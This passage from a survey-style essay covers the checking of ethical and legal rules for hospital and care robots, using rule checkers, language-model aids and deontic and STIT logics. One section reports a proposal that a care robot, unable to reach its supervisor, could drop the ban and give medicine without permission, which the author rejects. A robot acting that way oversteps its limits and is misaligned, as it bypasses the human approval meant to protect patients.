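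A missing time limit can cause similar trouble. One DAISY rule, printed without a duration, forbids the robot to examine patients of a particular religion unless the patient directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) treats a missing time limit as zero, so the robot could obey by waiting a moment and then examining the patient. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) requires a duration for every ban because a ban without one could disable the action permanently.

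### A fall and a smoke alarm

Each of ALMI's emergency rules is reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call for help. The fall rule then bans calls for b minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute s, the smoke rule requires a call between minute s and minute s + 2. The robot cannot obey both rules if s + 2 ≤ b, because the ban then covers the whole period in which it must call.

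| Length of the ban (b) | Alarms that the robot cannot answer in time |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Those in the first 2 minutes after the fall |
| 3 minutes | Those in the first minute after the fall |
| 1 minute | None |

An alarm at minute 3 causes no conflict even with the 4-minute ban, because the robot has until minute 5 to call and the ban ends at minute 4.

Calinescu and colleagues give the length of the ban as 4 minutes in their table of rules but 3 minutes in their text, where they suggest cutting it to 1 minute. They also write that the conflict arises if the alarm goes off within 3 minutes of the fall, but that window is too long for either length of ban. Their repair works for alarms after a fall whether they meant 3 minutes or 4.

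The shorter ban also weakens the protection of the person's wishes. If someone refuses a call, the rule now forbids one for only one minute. After that, it neither requires nor forbids a call.

The order of events matters too. Suppose the alarm goes off at minute 0, before any ban exists. A robot that calls at once obeys both rules, but the smoke rule gives it two minutes. If the robot is still waiting when the person falls at minute 1.5 and does not assent, the one-minute ban lasts until minute 2.5, past the call's deadline at minute 2. The shorter ban therefore solves the problem only if the robot answers alarms promptly.

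Elsewhere in the paper, Calinescu and colleagues say that a smoke alarm overrides the ban in the working robot, but their revised fall rule does not include this exception. Adding "and no smoke alarm is sounding" to the defeater would deal with alarms that start before the fall. The team would still need the shorter ban for later alarms, because the robot checks the defeater at the moment of the fall.

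### The patient who cannot answer

The fall rule has a more serious fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the defeater applies and the robot is not allowed to call for help. Calinescu and colleagues say the rules never allow a call for an unresponsive person. Strictly, the ban ends after 4 minutes, but no rule then requires the robot to call.

The mistake comes from using "does not assent" as a stand-in for exercising autonomy. The phrase covers both refusal and silence, but only a person who refuses is exercising autonomy. To separate the two, the revised rule also measures whether the person is responsive. The ban now applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. In every other case, the robot must call within 4 minutes.

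This repair needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception model to check for a response. If the model mistook a groan for an answer, the robot would again treat an injured person as someone refusing help, though now for one minute instead of four.

### Two ways to check a set of rules

People can find faults like these by reading three rules, but ALMI has 39. Researchers have built two main tools for checking larger sets.

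*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, which checks rules in pairs. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) applies the current methods and tools to a robot that helps people dress.

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain that the pairwise method turns each rule into a process in tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for systems that run side by side. A "tock" marks one unit of time passing. The method runs two of these processes together, and an event they share can happen only when both processes allow it. A model checker then searches for a point where nothing more can happen, or where only time can pass. Either result means that the two rules conflict.

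The worked example is a firefighting drone. One rule requires it to return home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air temperature is below 25 degrees. Another forbids it to return for five minutes after it sounds its alarm. The model checker found a sequence in which the battery becomes critical and the alarm sounds 13 seconds later. After another 47 seconds the drone gets stuck, because its minute to return home has run out and the second rule still forbids it to return.

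Checking rules in pairs keeps each search small. Getir Yaman and colleagues expect robots to have tens of rules, not hundreds, and even ALMI's 39 rules make only 741 pairs. The method skips pairs with no events in common, on the assumption that such rules cannot interfere with each other, but the lift case is an exception.

The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules at once. It translates them into first-order logic, in which every event has a time. The smoke rule becomes "for every alarm at time t, there is a call between t and t + 2". A satisfiability checker then looks for events and times that make all the statements true together. If it proves that none exist, LEGOS-SLEEC traces the proof back to the clauses responsible and highlights them for the people who wrote the rules.

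Checking the whole set lets the tool look for five kinds of problem. The examples below are based mostly on those in the two 2024 papers by Feng and colleagues, and the first is adapted to a ward.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| A rule that always leads to a conflict | Take a blood sample within 5 hours of admission, give a meal within 5 hours of the sample, and give no meal for 10 hours after admission |
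| A conflict in some situations only | A smoke alarm goes off just after a fall |
| A redundant rule | "Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request", when other rules require a signal at once and open curtains within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Rules that are too restrictive | Call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, although the robot's purpose includes staying for 30 minutes |
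| Rules that are insufficient | "Open the curtains on request unless the patient is undressed", which removes the duty to open them but does not forbid it |

A pairwise check can miss the redundant curtain rule, because neither of the other two rules makes it redundant alone. Before the tool can check for the last two problems, people must write down what the robot is for and what it must never do. The fault in the unconscious-person example is restrictive, so the tool can find it only if someone has stated that the robot should call for help in such cases.

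Every situational conflict the tool reports follows from the rules, but the tool can miss some, so an empty report does not prove that the rules have no such conflicts.

### What the checkers found

In the largest published test of LEGOS-SLEEC, in 2024, Feng and colleagues applied it to 233 rules from nine projects, including ALMI, DAISY, a dressing robot, a health monitor and several systems outside healthcare. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers had written the rules and reviewed them by hand.

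The tool found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases where the rules blocked something the system was meant to do, and 38 where they failed to prevent something harmful. It found no rule that always led to a conflict. These counts add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs gives 63. Checking each set took about 20 to 50 seconds on a laptop.

More than half of the problems were gaps in the rules, and the most common repair was to add a rule. Only 5 of the 20 conflicts came from the four health and care projects, and 8 came from a single system for monitoring drivers. The rule writers had already removed some conflicts during their review, so the test gives little idea of how many a first draft contains. The people who wrote the rules and judged the results also co-wrote the paper, though they did not develop the tool.

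A smaller experiment gives a better idea of how many problems first drafts contain. Feng, Marsso and colleagues had a lawyer and a doctor write rules for Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia at home. The pair followed the systematic procedure but had no checker, and their 57 rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who used the checker as they worked finished with 26 rules for the same robot and no remaining problems. The groups differed in expertise and wrote different rules, so the checker may not explain the whole difference. The groups that used the checker also took at least twice as long.

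Later work has tried to make the results easier to understand. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed irrelevant details from the tool's reports and tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved conflicts faster with it, and the average time fell by about two-fifths. The clearer reports may explain only part of this improvement, because each person used the old and new versions on different projects and the new version also completed code automatically.

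### Help from language models

SLEEC-TK's output is harder for a lawyer or nurse to read because it is a bare list of events and tocks. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu added a language model that explains each conflict in plain language and suggests two repairs (*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, 2025).

They tested it with two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes per task to fix four faulty rules, first with the language model and then by hand. With the model, both groups fixed all four rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. By hand, each group fixed two before time ran out. Because both groups used the model first, practice cannot explain their better results with it, but tiredness during the second task might.

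The experiment measured whether the conflicts disappeared but did not assess whether the repaired rules were good. Deleting a rule is often the quickest way to end a conflict. The model's possible repairs include "remove rule", and a set without the smoke rule would easily pass the conflict check.

Feng, Marsso and colleagues used a language model for a different problem, which is that the checkers treat the names of events as labels without meaning. Suppose one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A muted robot cannot deliver a warning, but a checker will not report the conflict unless someone adds the fact that the two events cannot happen together.

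The researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest such facts for the nine projects from the larger test. It suggested 103, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged 53 correct. With those facts added, the checker found 13 new problems: 7 redundant rules and 6 rules that always led to a conflict. The earlier test had found no such conflicting rules in the same projects. Five of the six were in DAISY, the triage system.

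So the earlier check found no conflicts only because the rule writers had left some facts unstated. The suggestions had low accuracy partly because they came from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Someone who knows the ward would still have to review the list, because one wrong fact can create a false conflict or hide a real one.

### The lift case as two rules

The lift case needs only two short rules:

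- when PainReliefReady then PainReliefDelivered within 10 minutes
- when BloodReady then BloodDelivered within 8 minutes

Neither checker would find a problem with these rules. The pairwise method would skip them because they share no events. LEGOS-SLEEC would easily find a solution, since the rules don't limit where the robots can be at any time and so allow both deliveries to arrive at minute 6, or even at minute 0.

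The missing facts concern the building. A robot that enters the lift occupies it for 6 minutes, the other robot cannot enter during that time, and each delivery arrives 6 minutes after its robot enters. The extended rule language of Feng, Marsso and colleagues can express the first two facts with "when … then … for" and "forbids", and the third by combining several statements. Their program would not have suggested all of these facts by itself, because it searches only for links between two events or between two measures. The lift involves links between an event and a measure, such as a robot entering and the lift being busy, and the researchers leave people to identify those.

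Given these facts, the rules contradict each other whenever both deliveries become ready at minute 0, because the second cannot arrive before minute 12. More generally, one delivery will be late if the pain relief is ready less than 4 minutes before the blood or less than 2 minutes after it, even if each robot leaves as soon as it can. If nurses loaded the robots at random times, the gap between the two ready times would sometimes fall within this six-minute window without anyone making a mistake.

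Small modelling choices can change whether the checker reports a conflict. With a 12-minute deadline for the pain relief, both deliveries can be on time only if the lift becomes free at exactly minute 6. If the engineer defines the 6-minute period to include its last instant, robot A has to wait a moment longer, and the checker reports a conflict that staff on a real ward would never notice.

The engineer also has to choose the right check. LEGOS-SLEEC finds situational conflicts by looking for a required action that other rules have already blocked. At minute 0 nothing blocks either delivery, and each would be possible without the other, so this search may well miss the lift case. A more reliable method is to state as one of the robots' purposes that they can handle both requests at minute 0. The tool then checks directly whether any sequence of events fits that purpose and all the rules,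 and it should find none.

A hospital could remove the contradiction by adding "otherwise AlertNurse within 1 minute" to the pain relief rule. The blood then goes first, the pain relief misses its deadline at minute 10, and robot A alerts a nurse by minute 11. This decides which patient waits, since only the pain relief rule has an alternative. If the hospital adds the same words to both rules, either robot can go first. But the rules would then allow both robots to stay where they are and alert a nurse when their deadlines pass, because "otherwise" does not require a robot to have tried to meet its deadline.

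## Expressing a conflict between permitted actions in logic

SLEEC rules specify what each robot must do. A hospital also has to specify what each robot may do, and what the two may do together. In the lift case, robot A may enter and robot B may enter, but they may not both enter. Deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, can express all three facts at once. Expressing which robot is responsible for what is harder in this logic.

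### Standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic. O(X) means that X ought to be the case. X is forbidden if O(not X) holds. Otherwise X is permitted, written P(X). Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, give the system two rules and three axioms. In the table, ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

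| Part | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | From X and X → Y, infer Y | Ordinary "if … then" reasoning |
| Rule 2 | From a proof of X, infer O(X) | Whatever is provable ought to be so |
| Axiom 1 | Every tautology | Statements such as "X or not X" hold |
| Axiom 2 | O(X → Y) → (O(X) → O(Y)) | If X ought to bring Y with it, and X is obligatory, then Y is obligatory |
| Axiom 3 | O(X) → ¬O(¬X) | Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden |

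Rule 2 applies only to statements that someone has proved, so if the blood is late, it does not follow that it ought to be late. The rule does make logical truths such as "robot A is in the lift or it is not" obligatory. Uzquiano, in *Deontic Logic*, finds it hard to see such a truth as a duty, but the result is harmless if O(X) only means that X follows from the norms in force.

Logicians usually interpret these formulas with possible worlds, an approach that Follesdal (1971) describes. Some worlds are ideal alternatives to the present one. O(X) is true if X is true in every ideal world, and P(X) is true if X is true in at least one.

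### Two obligations that clash

Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing* defines a moral dilemma by three statements: X is obligatory, Y is obligatory, and doing both is physically impossible. The lift case has this form. Let Pain stand for "the pain relief arrives by minute 10" and Blood for "the blood arrives by minute 8".

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(Pain) | Robot A's norm |
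| 2 | O(Blood) | Robot B's norm |
| 3 | Pain → ¬Blood | Proved from the facts about the lift |
| 4 | O(Pain → ¬Blood) | Line 3 and rule 2 |
| 5 | O(Pain) → O(¬Blood) | Line 4 and axiom 2 |
| 6 | O(¬Blood) | Lines 1 and 5, rule 1 |
| 7 | ¬O(¬Blood) | Line 2 and axiom 3 |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Line 6 is strange even on its own, because no hospital rule says that the blood should be late. It follows because, in this logic, any unavoidable consequence of fulfilling an obligation is also obligatory.

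The contradiction matters in practice because anything can be proved from it. A theorem prover working from these norms could prove that robot B ought to leave the blood in the basement. It could also prove that the robots comply with every norm, whether or not they do.

Deleting axiom 3 does not help much, because lines 2 and 6 would still make "the blood is on time and not on time" obligatory. Everything follows from that contradiction, so axiom 2 would make everything obligatory.

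Scheutz and Malle derive the same contradiction from the principle that "ought implies can". If Pain and Blood are each obligatory, then their combination is also obligatory and must therefore be possible, but it isn't. They also suggest that a robot could use the principle to escape some dilemmas. In their example, a care robot must keep a patient's pain low but may not give medicine without a supervisor's permission, and the connection to the supervisor is down. Since the robot cannot obtain permission, it has no obligation to obtain it. Scheutz and Malle conclude that the robot can then drop the ban as well and give the medicine.

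That last step looks wrong to me as a piece of logic, and dangerous in a hospital.

The robot can obey the ban by not giving the medicine, so "ought implies can" gives no reason to drop the ban. The principle doesn't help with the lift either, because each robot could meet its own obligation if the other stayed away.

### Two permissions that cannot both be used

Permissions behave differently. In a model with two worlds, both ideal, robot A enters the lift in one and robot B enters it in the other.

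| Statement | World 1 | World 2 | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A enters | True | False | Yes |
| Robot B enters | False | True | Yes |
| Both enter | False | False | No |

Each robot enters in at least one ideal world, so each has permission to enter. They never both enter in the same ideal world, so entering together is forbidden. The model satisfies every axiom, which proves that the three norms are consistent. In this logic, O(X) and O(Y) together imply O(X and Y), but permission for X and permission for Y do not imply permission for both together.

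Each robot can therefore pass its own check even when the robots' joint action is impermissible. Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots should perform only provably permissible actions. That test has to cover the joint action, because a program that checked each robot separately would approve both A's entry and B's entry, and the robots would meet in the doorway.

Checking every pair of robots can miss a conflict. If three robots share two chargers, any two can charge at once, so only a check of all three finds the conflict.

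### Seeing to it that the blood arrives

O(Blood) means that the blood ought to arrive on time, but it does not specify which agent is responsible. STIT logic, short for "sees to it that", adds the agents. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (Khaitovich, 2022) summarises how it works. At any moment, several futures are possible. Each choice open to an agent is a set of those futures, and every future belongs to exactly one of the agent's choices. By choosing, the agent rules out all futures outside the chosen set.

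An agent sees to it that X if X is true in every future that its choice leaves open. The formula [A] X means that robot A sees to it that X. The symbol ◇ means "in at least one possible future", so ◇[A] X means that A has a choice that guarantees X. For example, robot A can guarantee that it is not in the lift by waiting, but this does not guarantee that the blood arrives on time, because robot B might wait too.

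van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, add an operator for "agent i ought to see to it that". At every moment at least one of an agent's choices is ideal, and the agent ought to see to whatever is true in all the futures that its ideal choices leave open. Earlier versions derived the ideal choices from numerical values for outcomes. This one needs no numbers, so a hospital can use it without accepting a utilitarian theory.

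### The independence condition

STIT logics usually assume that agents are independent, meaning that every combination of their choices is possible. For two robots the condition is:

*For every choice X open to A and every choice Y open to B at the same moment, X ∩ Y ≠ ∅.*

The condition requires at least one future that belongs to both robots' choices. With more robots, any selection of one choice per robot must have a future that belongs to all the selected choices. The axiom for two robots is (◇[A] X ∧ ◇[B] Y) → ◇([A] X ∧ [B] Y), where ∧ means "and". Khaitovich explains it as the requirement that no agent can deprive another of an available choice.

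Robots at a lift door do exactly that to each other. Suppose the choices are "take the lift" and "wait".

| | B takes the lift | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the lift** | No possible future | Possible |
| **A waits** | Possible | Possible |

The empty cell violates the condition. A prover given the axiom would derive a contradiction from the facts about the lift, even if no obligations were stated.

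Adding obligations makes the problem clearer. In van Berkel and Lyon's logic, an agent that ought to see to something has a choice that guarantees it. They point out that independence then makes the ideal choices of different agents jointly possible. If A ought to see to Pain and B ought to see to Blood, there must be a future in which both hold, but the lift makes that future impossible. The logic can therefore express each robot's duty but not a conflict between the two duties.

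Independence is still a reasonable assumption about decisions, because two robots that decide at the same instant can't affect each other's decisions, only what happens afterwards. "Take the lift" is a poor description of a decision because it implies that the robot gets the lift. There are at least three ways to repair the model.

### Asking for the lift

An engineer can replace "take the lift" with "request the lift". At the first moment, each robot either requests it or doesn't, and all four combinations are possible. At the next moment, the arbiter grants the lift to one of the robots that requested it, and independence holds at both moments.

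The drawback is that robot A can no longer guarantee its delivery, because whatever A does, there is a possible future in which the arbiter favours B. If A only has a duty to do what it can, and "can" means "has a choice that guarantees it", then A must make its request in time but has no duty to deliver on time.

Other meanings of "can" give other answers. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2020) compares ten versions of the principle. Here are four, applied to robot A at the moment when it can make a request.

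| Version | What an obligation requires | Can A have a duty to deliver on time? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual possibility | The delivery is on time in some future | Yes |
| Opportunity | It is on time in some future and late in another | Yes |
| Ability | A has a choice that guarantees it is on time | No |
| Control | A has that choice and another that guarantees it is late | No |

Under either weaker version, both robots can still have a duty to deliver even though one of them must fail. The hospital then has to accept that a robot may break a norm through no fault of its own.

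The arbiter must now resolve the dilemma. Once it has received both requests, it can attend to Pain or to Blood but not to both, so a duty to attend to each would bring back the contradiction. Its duties must instead come from a priority order, and the engineer must also verify the arbiter's program.

### Leaving out the impossible combination

Another repair is to give up independence. *Action and Agency in Norm-Governed Multi-agent Systems* (Sergot, 2008) describes norms in a transition system, which consists of states and the possible steps between them. If two robots can't enter together, the model has no step in which both do. The logic stays consistent because some combination of actions is always possible, even when not every combination is. The language also comes with a model checker.

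Sergot distinguishes system norms, which express what the designer considers acceptable behaviour overall, from agent-specific norms, which guide one agent and are part of its program. In the lift case, suppose each step covers the whole period until both deadlines have passed, and the system norm is that the lift must not stand idle.

| Step | Robot A's norm | Robot B's norm | System norm |
|---|---|---|---|
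| A goes first | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| B goes first | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Neither goes | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The table distinguishes a failure of the system from a failure of one robot, a distinction a hospital would want to make after an incident. Responsibility is harder. Under a common definition, an agent brings about a result if the result holds in every possible step where the agent acts the same way, and some other possible step would have avoided it.

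Suppose B goes first and the pain relief is late. B brought this about, since its going first always makes the pain relief late. A also brought it about, since its holding back always makes the pain relief late and its going first would have avoided the delay. A therefore shares responsibility for the late delivery, even though the lift was full.

In a more detailed model, each robot either tries to enter or holds back, and if both try, either may get in. If both try and B gets in, A did not bring about the late pain relief, because A's attempt could have succeeded. Neither did B, because B's attempt could have failed. The answer has changed from "both robots" to "neither robot" only because the engineer modelled entry in more detail. Independence also holds again, since every combination of trying and holding back is possible.

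A hospital can still use such a model to find out which norms the robots break, but it shouldn't use one to assign blame until people have agreed on the level of detail.

### An obligation for the pair

The hospital could also give the obligation to both robots as a group. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2013) uses an operator for group action, under which a group sees to it that X if its members' combined choices guarantee X, whatever anyone else does.

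Suppose two robots can each drive to the lift or hold back, and if both drive, they block the doorway until both deliveries are late. At least one delivery is then on time only if exactly one robot drives. Neither robot can guarantee an on-time delivery alone, because it depends on the other robot doing the opposite. The pair can guarantee one, so the pair can have a duty to do so under the "ability" version of "ought implies can".

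Even with a group obligation, the pair has no combined choice that gets both deliveries there on time, so its duty has to be the weaker one. A group obligation also doesn't restore independence by itself, which is why the choices here are driving and holding back rather than taking the lift.

The main drawback is that the duty doesn't specify which robot should drive. If both robots hold back, the pair has failed, but neither robot has broken a norm of its own. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, note that an "ought" without a named agent could require this kind of coordination. They doubt that the law should use such an "ought", because legal duties fall on particular agents. A hospital with robots from two suppliers would face the same difficulty, and someone would have to turn the pair's duty into one instruction for each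 robot.

### An arbiter with incomplete information

None of these repairs deals with what the arbiter knows. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) defines an agent's obligation as the available action with the best expected value, given what the agent knows.

The standard example is a puzzle about ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers can block only one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten miners, and blocking the wrong one kills them all. If the rescuers block neither, one miner dies. The miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one saves five on average, while blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither, although they know that one of the other two actions would save all ten.

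An arbiter could be in a similar position if it knew that one of the two patients was getting worse but not which one. If a nurse were free to check, briefly delaying both deliveries might be better than guessing, provided the check took no longer than the two minutes that the blood delivery can wait.

Cignarale's logic fits the arbiter better than the robots, because it assigns each decision to one agent and does not cover simultaneous actions. It also treats all the situations that the agent considers possible as equally likely. If two actions tie for the best value, both are obligatory, and Cignarale leaves open how to choose between them. For the lift, it would be better to describe a tie as two permissions, so that the arbiter may send either robot first.

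### When the medicine is already late

Whichever robot goes first, one patient's delivery will be late, and the robot still has an obligation to that patient. Van der Torre and Tan define a contrary-to-duty obligation as one that applies only if another obligation has been violated. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles such obligations badly.

Bringsjord and colleagues give a surgical version of Chisholm's paradox. The right-hand column applies the same pattern to robot A, assuming the hospital doesn't want needless alerts.

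| | Surgeon | Robot A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jones ought to operate | The pain relief ought to be on time |
| 2 | It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient he will | It ought to be that if the pain relief is on time, the robot does not alert a nurse |
| 3 | If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will | If the pain relief is late, the robot ought to alert a nurse |
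| 4 | Jones does not operate | The pain relief is late |

By axiom 2, statements 1 and 2 imply that Jones is obliged to tell the patient. Statements 3 and 4 imply that he is obliged not to, but axiom 3 rules out having both obligations. Similarly, robot A ought to alert a nurse and ought not to.

The lift dilemma came from a real shortage of lifts, which no choice of logic can fix. Nothing is wrong with the norms here. Bringsjord and colleagues think it likely that the surgeon's situation has occurred in some hospital, and they want robots to handle it because people will sometimes fail in their duties even if robots never do.

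One solution is to make obligations conditional. "X is obligatory given Y" then means that X is true in the best of the worlds where Y is true, according to a ranking that people still have to supply. For robot A, the best outcome is a punctual delivery with no alert, the next best is a late delivery with an alert, and the worst is a late delivery with no alert. The alert is therefore obligatory given a late delivery but not given a punctual one, which avoids a contradiction.

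Another solution is to say when each obligation applies. Rong and Ding's logic has operators for "next" and "until". If each step lasts a minute, nested uses of "next" can express a deadline at minute 8, while "until" can express a duty to keep a nurse informed until the medicine arrives. A robot's duties can change from one moment to the next, so a duty at minute 0 to be on time does not contradict a duty at minute 10 to send an alert. Rong and Ding also prove that the logic is decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether a formula is valid. They keep independence, so an engineer would have to model the lift with requests. Anyone who uses "until" should check the order of its two parts, because the paper's explanation and its formal definition put them in opposite orders.

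Relying on time alone serves the patient in pain poorly. If the blood goes first, the pain relief is certain to be delayed from minute 0, but the "otherwise AlertNurse" rule may not alert the nurse until a minute before the medicine arrives. STIT logic can express a better condition, "the pain relief is late in every remaining future". This becomes true as soon as robot B enters the lift, which gives the nurse 12 minutes to help the patient.

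The rule also doesn't require the robot to deliver the medicine once the deadline has passed. After minute 10, delivering on time is impossible, so under "ought implies can" that duty lapses. Only the duty to send the alert remains, and a robot that has sent it could keep the pain relief in its cabinet without breaking any norm. The hospital needs to add a duty to deliver late medicine as soon as the lift allows.

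## A proof about two intensive care robots

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues applied deontic logic to a small hospital example. It is set in 2020, when they imagined teams of robots would provide much of health care. Two robots work overnight in an intensive care unit. R1 looks after a patient on life support, who should come off it gradually as her strength returns. R2 looks after a patient in fair condition but extreme pain, which takes a very costly medicine to control.

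Each robot can do one harmful thing. R1 can end its patient's life support without human authorisation to give her organs to five people on waiting lists. R2 can delay its patient's pain relief to save money for a hospital that is short of it. The people in charge have to choose an ethical code that prevents both.

### Four codes and four outcomes

There are four candidate codes. (The letter O here names a code and has nothing to do with the operator O(X).)

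| Code | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| J | Must end life support | No instruction |
| J* | Must end life support | Must delay the pain relief |
| O | No instruction | Must not delay the pain relief |
| O* | Must not end life support | Must not delay the pain relief |

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and O is closer to common sense. Each starred code contains its unstarred version and adds an instruction for the other robot. Bringsjord and colleagues write the instructions in a STIT logic based on the work of the philosopher John Horty, so each "must" means that a particular robot ought to see to it that something happens.

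They then label the four possible outcomes, from +!! for the best to −!! for the worst. They use symbols instead of numbers to avoid suggesting that anyone has to add up utilities.

| | R2 gives pain relief on time | R2 delays it |
|---|---|---|
| **R1 continues life support** | +!! | − |
| **R1 ends life support** | −! | −!! |

### The proof

The proof needs one more assumption, which is that both robots meet their strict obligations.

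| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O* is in force | Supposition |
| 2 | O is in force | Line 1, since O* contains O |
| 3 | R2 ought to see to it that the pain relief is on time | Line 2 and code O |
| 4 | R1 ought to see to it that life support continues | Line 1 and code O* |
| 5 | R2 sees to it that the pain relief is on time | Line 3 and the assumption |
| 6 | R1 sees to it that life support continues | Line 4 and the assumption |
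| 7 | The outcome is +!! | Lines 5 and 6, and the outcome labels |

Lines 5 and 6 leave a small gap. Bringsjord and colleagues call an obligation strict if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to something, but the codes contain only ordinary obligations, in which a robot ought to see to something. Horty's logic closes this gap. A robot's obligations at a given moment are the same in every future open at that moment, and anything true in all those futures counts as something the robot ought to see to. Every ordinary obligation is therefore also strict, so the assumption means that the robots never break any obligation.

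To show that another code falls short, it is enough to describe one situation that fits the code but lacks the best outcome.

| Code | Possible outcomes | Does +!! follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | −! or −!! | No |
| J* | −!! | No |
| O | +!! or −! | No |
| O* | +!! | Yes |

Under O, R2 delivers the pain relief, but R1 has no instruction and may end life support. The best outcome is still possible if R1 happens to behave well, but the code does not guarantee it.

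Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, checked the example again without assuming that the robots comply. They translated it into standard deontic logic and supposed that O* is in force but something other than the best outcome is permitted. Some ideal world would then lack the best outcome. But in every ideal world under O*, life support continues and the pain relief is on time, which is labelled the best outcome. Their theorem prover, Hyper, found this contradiction in about 2.6 seconds, nearly all of it spent translating the formulas. Further tests confirmed that the other three codes are not enough.

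### Acting only with a proof

The example illustrates a general method. People choose an ethical code, and experts write it in a deontic logic. Engineers add general facts, for instance about the order of events in time, and facts about the particular place, such as the hospital's floor plan. A robot may perform an action only if a program can prove from the code and these facts that the action is permissible. The robot must also perform every relevant obligatory action, "subject to ties and conflicts among available actions", an exception that covers the lift case.

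If the software cannot reach a verdict, the robot must consult people and suspend its action until they decide. In the talk *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, Bringsjord (2006) gave the reason that "machines are such dim reasoners". He did not trust testing either, because a robot can pass every trial and still fail later.

This is a strict standard, since even a harmless action is not allowed until the program finds a proof. The fallback also suits R1 much better than R2. The life support presumably keeps running if R1 stops, but if R2 stops, its patient's pain relief is late, which O* forbids. Both robots in the lift case have the same problem as R2, because a pause makes their deliveries late.

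### Obedient robots and hand-written labels

The proof evaluates the ethical codes but does not verify the robots, because no line of it concerns their software. If a fault made R2 late every night, the proof would still be valid, but the assumption behind lines 5 and 6 would be false. To verify the robots, an engineer would have to replace that assumption with evidence about their programs, for example by model checking them.

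The researchers chose the outcome labels, which don't follow from the logic. If someone swapped the labels for the best and worst outcomes, an equally short proof would show that only J* guarantees the "best" one. The formulas leave out the five people waiting for organs, who are the reason for ending life support. O* also consists of exactly the two obligations that the best outcome requires, so its success is unsurprising. The example is good evidence that software can carry out this kind of reasoning, but it does little to help a hospital choose an ethical code.

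A prover can also give a misleading "yes". If someone loaded J and O* together by mistake, R1 ought both to end life support and to continue it, and from that contradiction the prover would confirm both the best outcome and the worst. Furbach and colleagues treat checking norms for consistency as a separate task, and a hospital should run that check first.

The method has the same problem when applied to the lift. The intensive care robots never need the same object, and all four combinations of their actions are possible, so the example satisfies the independence condition. For the lift, if the code required both deliveries on time, the engineer's assumption that the robots comply would contradict the facts, and the prover would then confirm that both arrive on time.

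The engineer could leave out the impossible outcome and keep "the blood is late" and "the pain relief is late". Someone would then have to label one of these as better before the method could recommend a code.

### Robots that disagree about the facts

Later work from the same laboratory deals with a different kind of conflict. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes an adjudicator, a program that must make an ethical recommendation despite receiving incompatible reports from other machines.

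In their example, a military squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack. The squad must decide whether to destroy the building, which may have civilians inside. The adjudicator follows the doctrine of double effect, which the smart home also used. The only one of the doctrine's conditions in doubt is that the good effects must outweigh the bad by a large enough margin.

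The adjudicator holds each belief at one of four levels. At level 1, at least one source supports the claim. At level 2, believing the claim is more reasonable than withholding judgement, and at level 3 it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite. Level 4 requires every source to agree. Other things being equal, a view is more reasonable if more sources hold it.

| Source | Report | Is the condition met? | Level of the belief that it is not met |
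|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone | Nobody is inside | No | 3 |
| Low-altitude drone with a software bug | Someone is both inside and not inside | No judgement | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar | Two people are assembling a weapon | Yes | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone after repair | The two are civilians with a car engine | No | 3 |

The adjudicator finishes at level 3 and does not sanction the attack. The reasoning about each report took between 2.9 and 3.8 seconds.

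The recommendation is sensible, but the final count behind it is odd because it still includes the high-altitude drone's report, although the radar and the repaired drone have both found people in the building. The two drones agree that the condition is not met, but for incompatible reasons. Without the high-altitude drone, the sources would be split one against one. The fall from level 2 to level 1 also does not seem to follow from the definitions, because level 2 compares the sources that believe a claim with those that withhold judgement, and the radar's report added to neither group.

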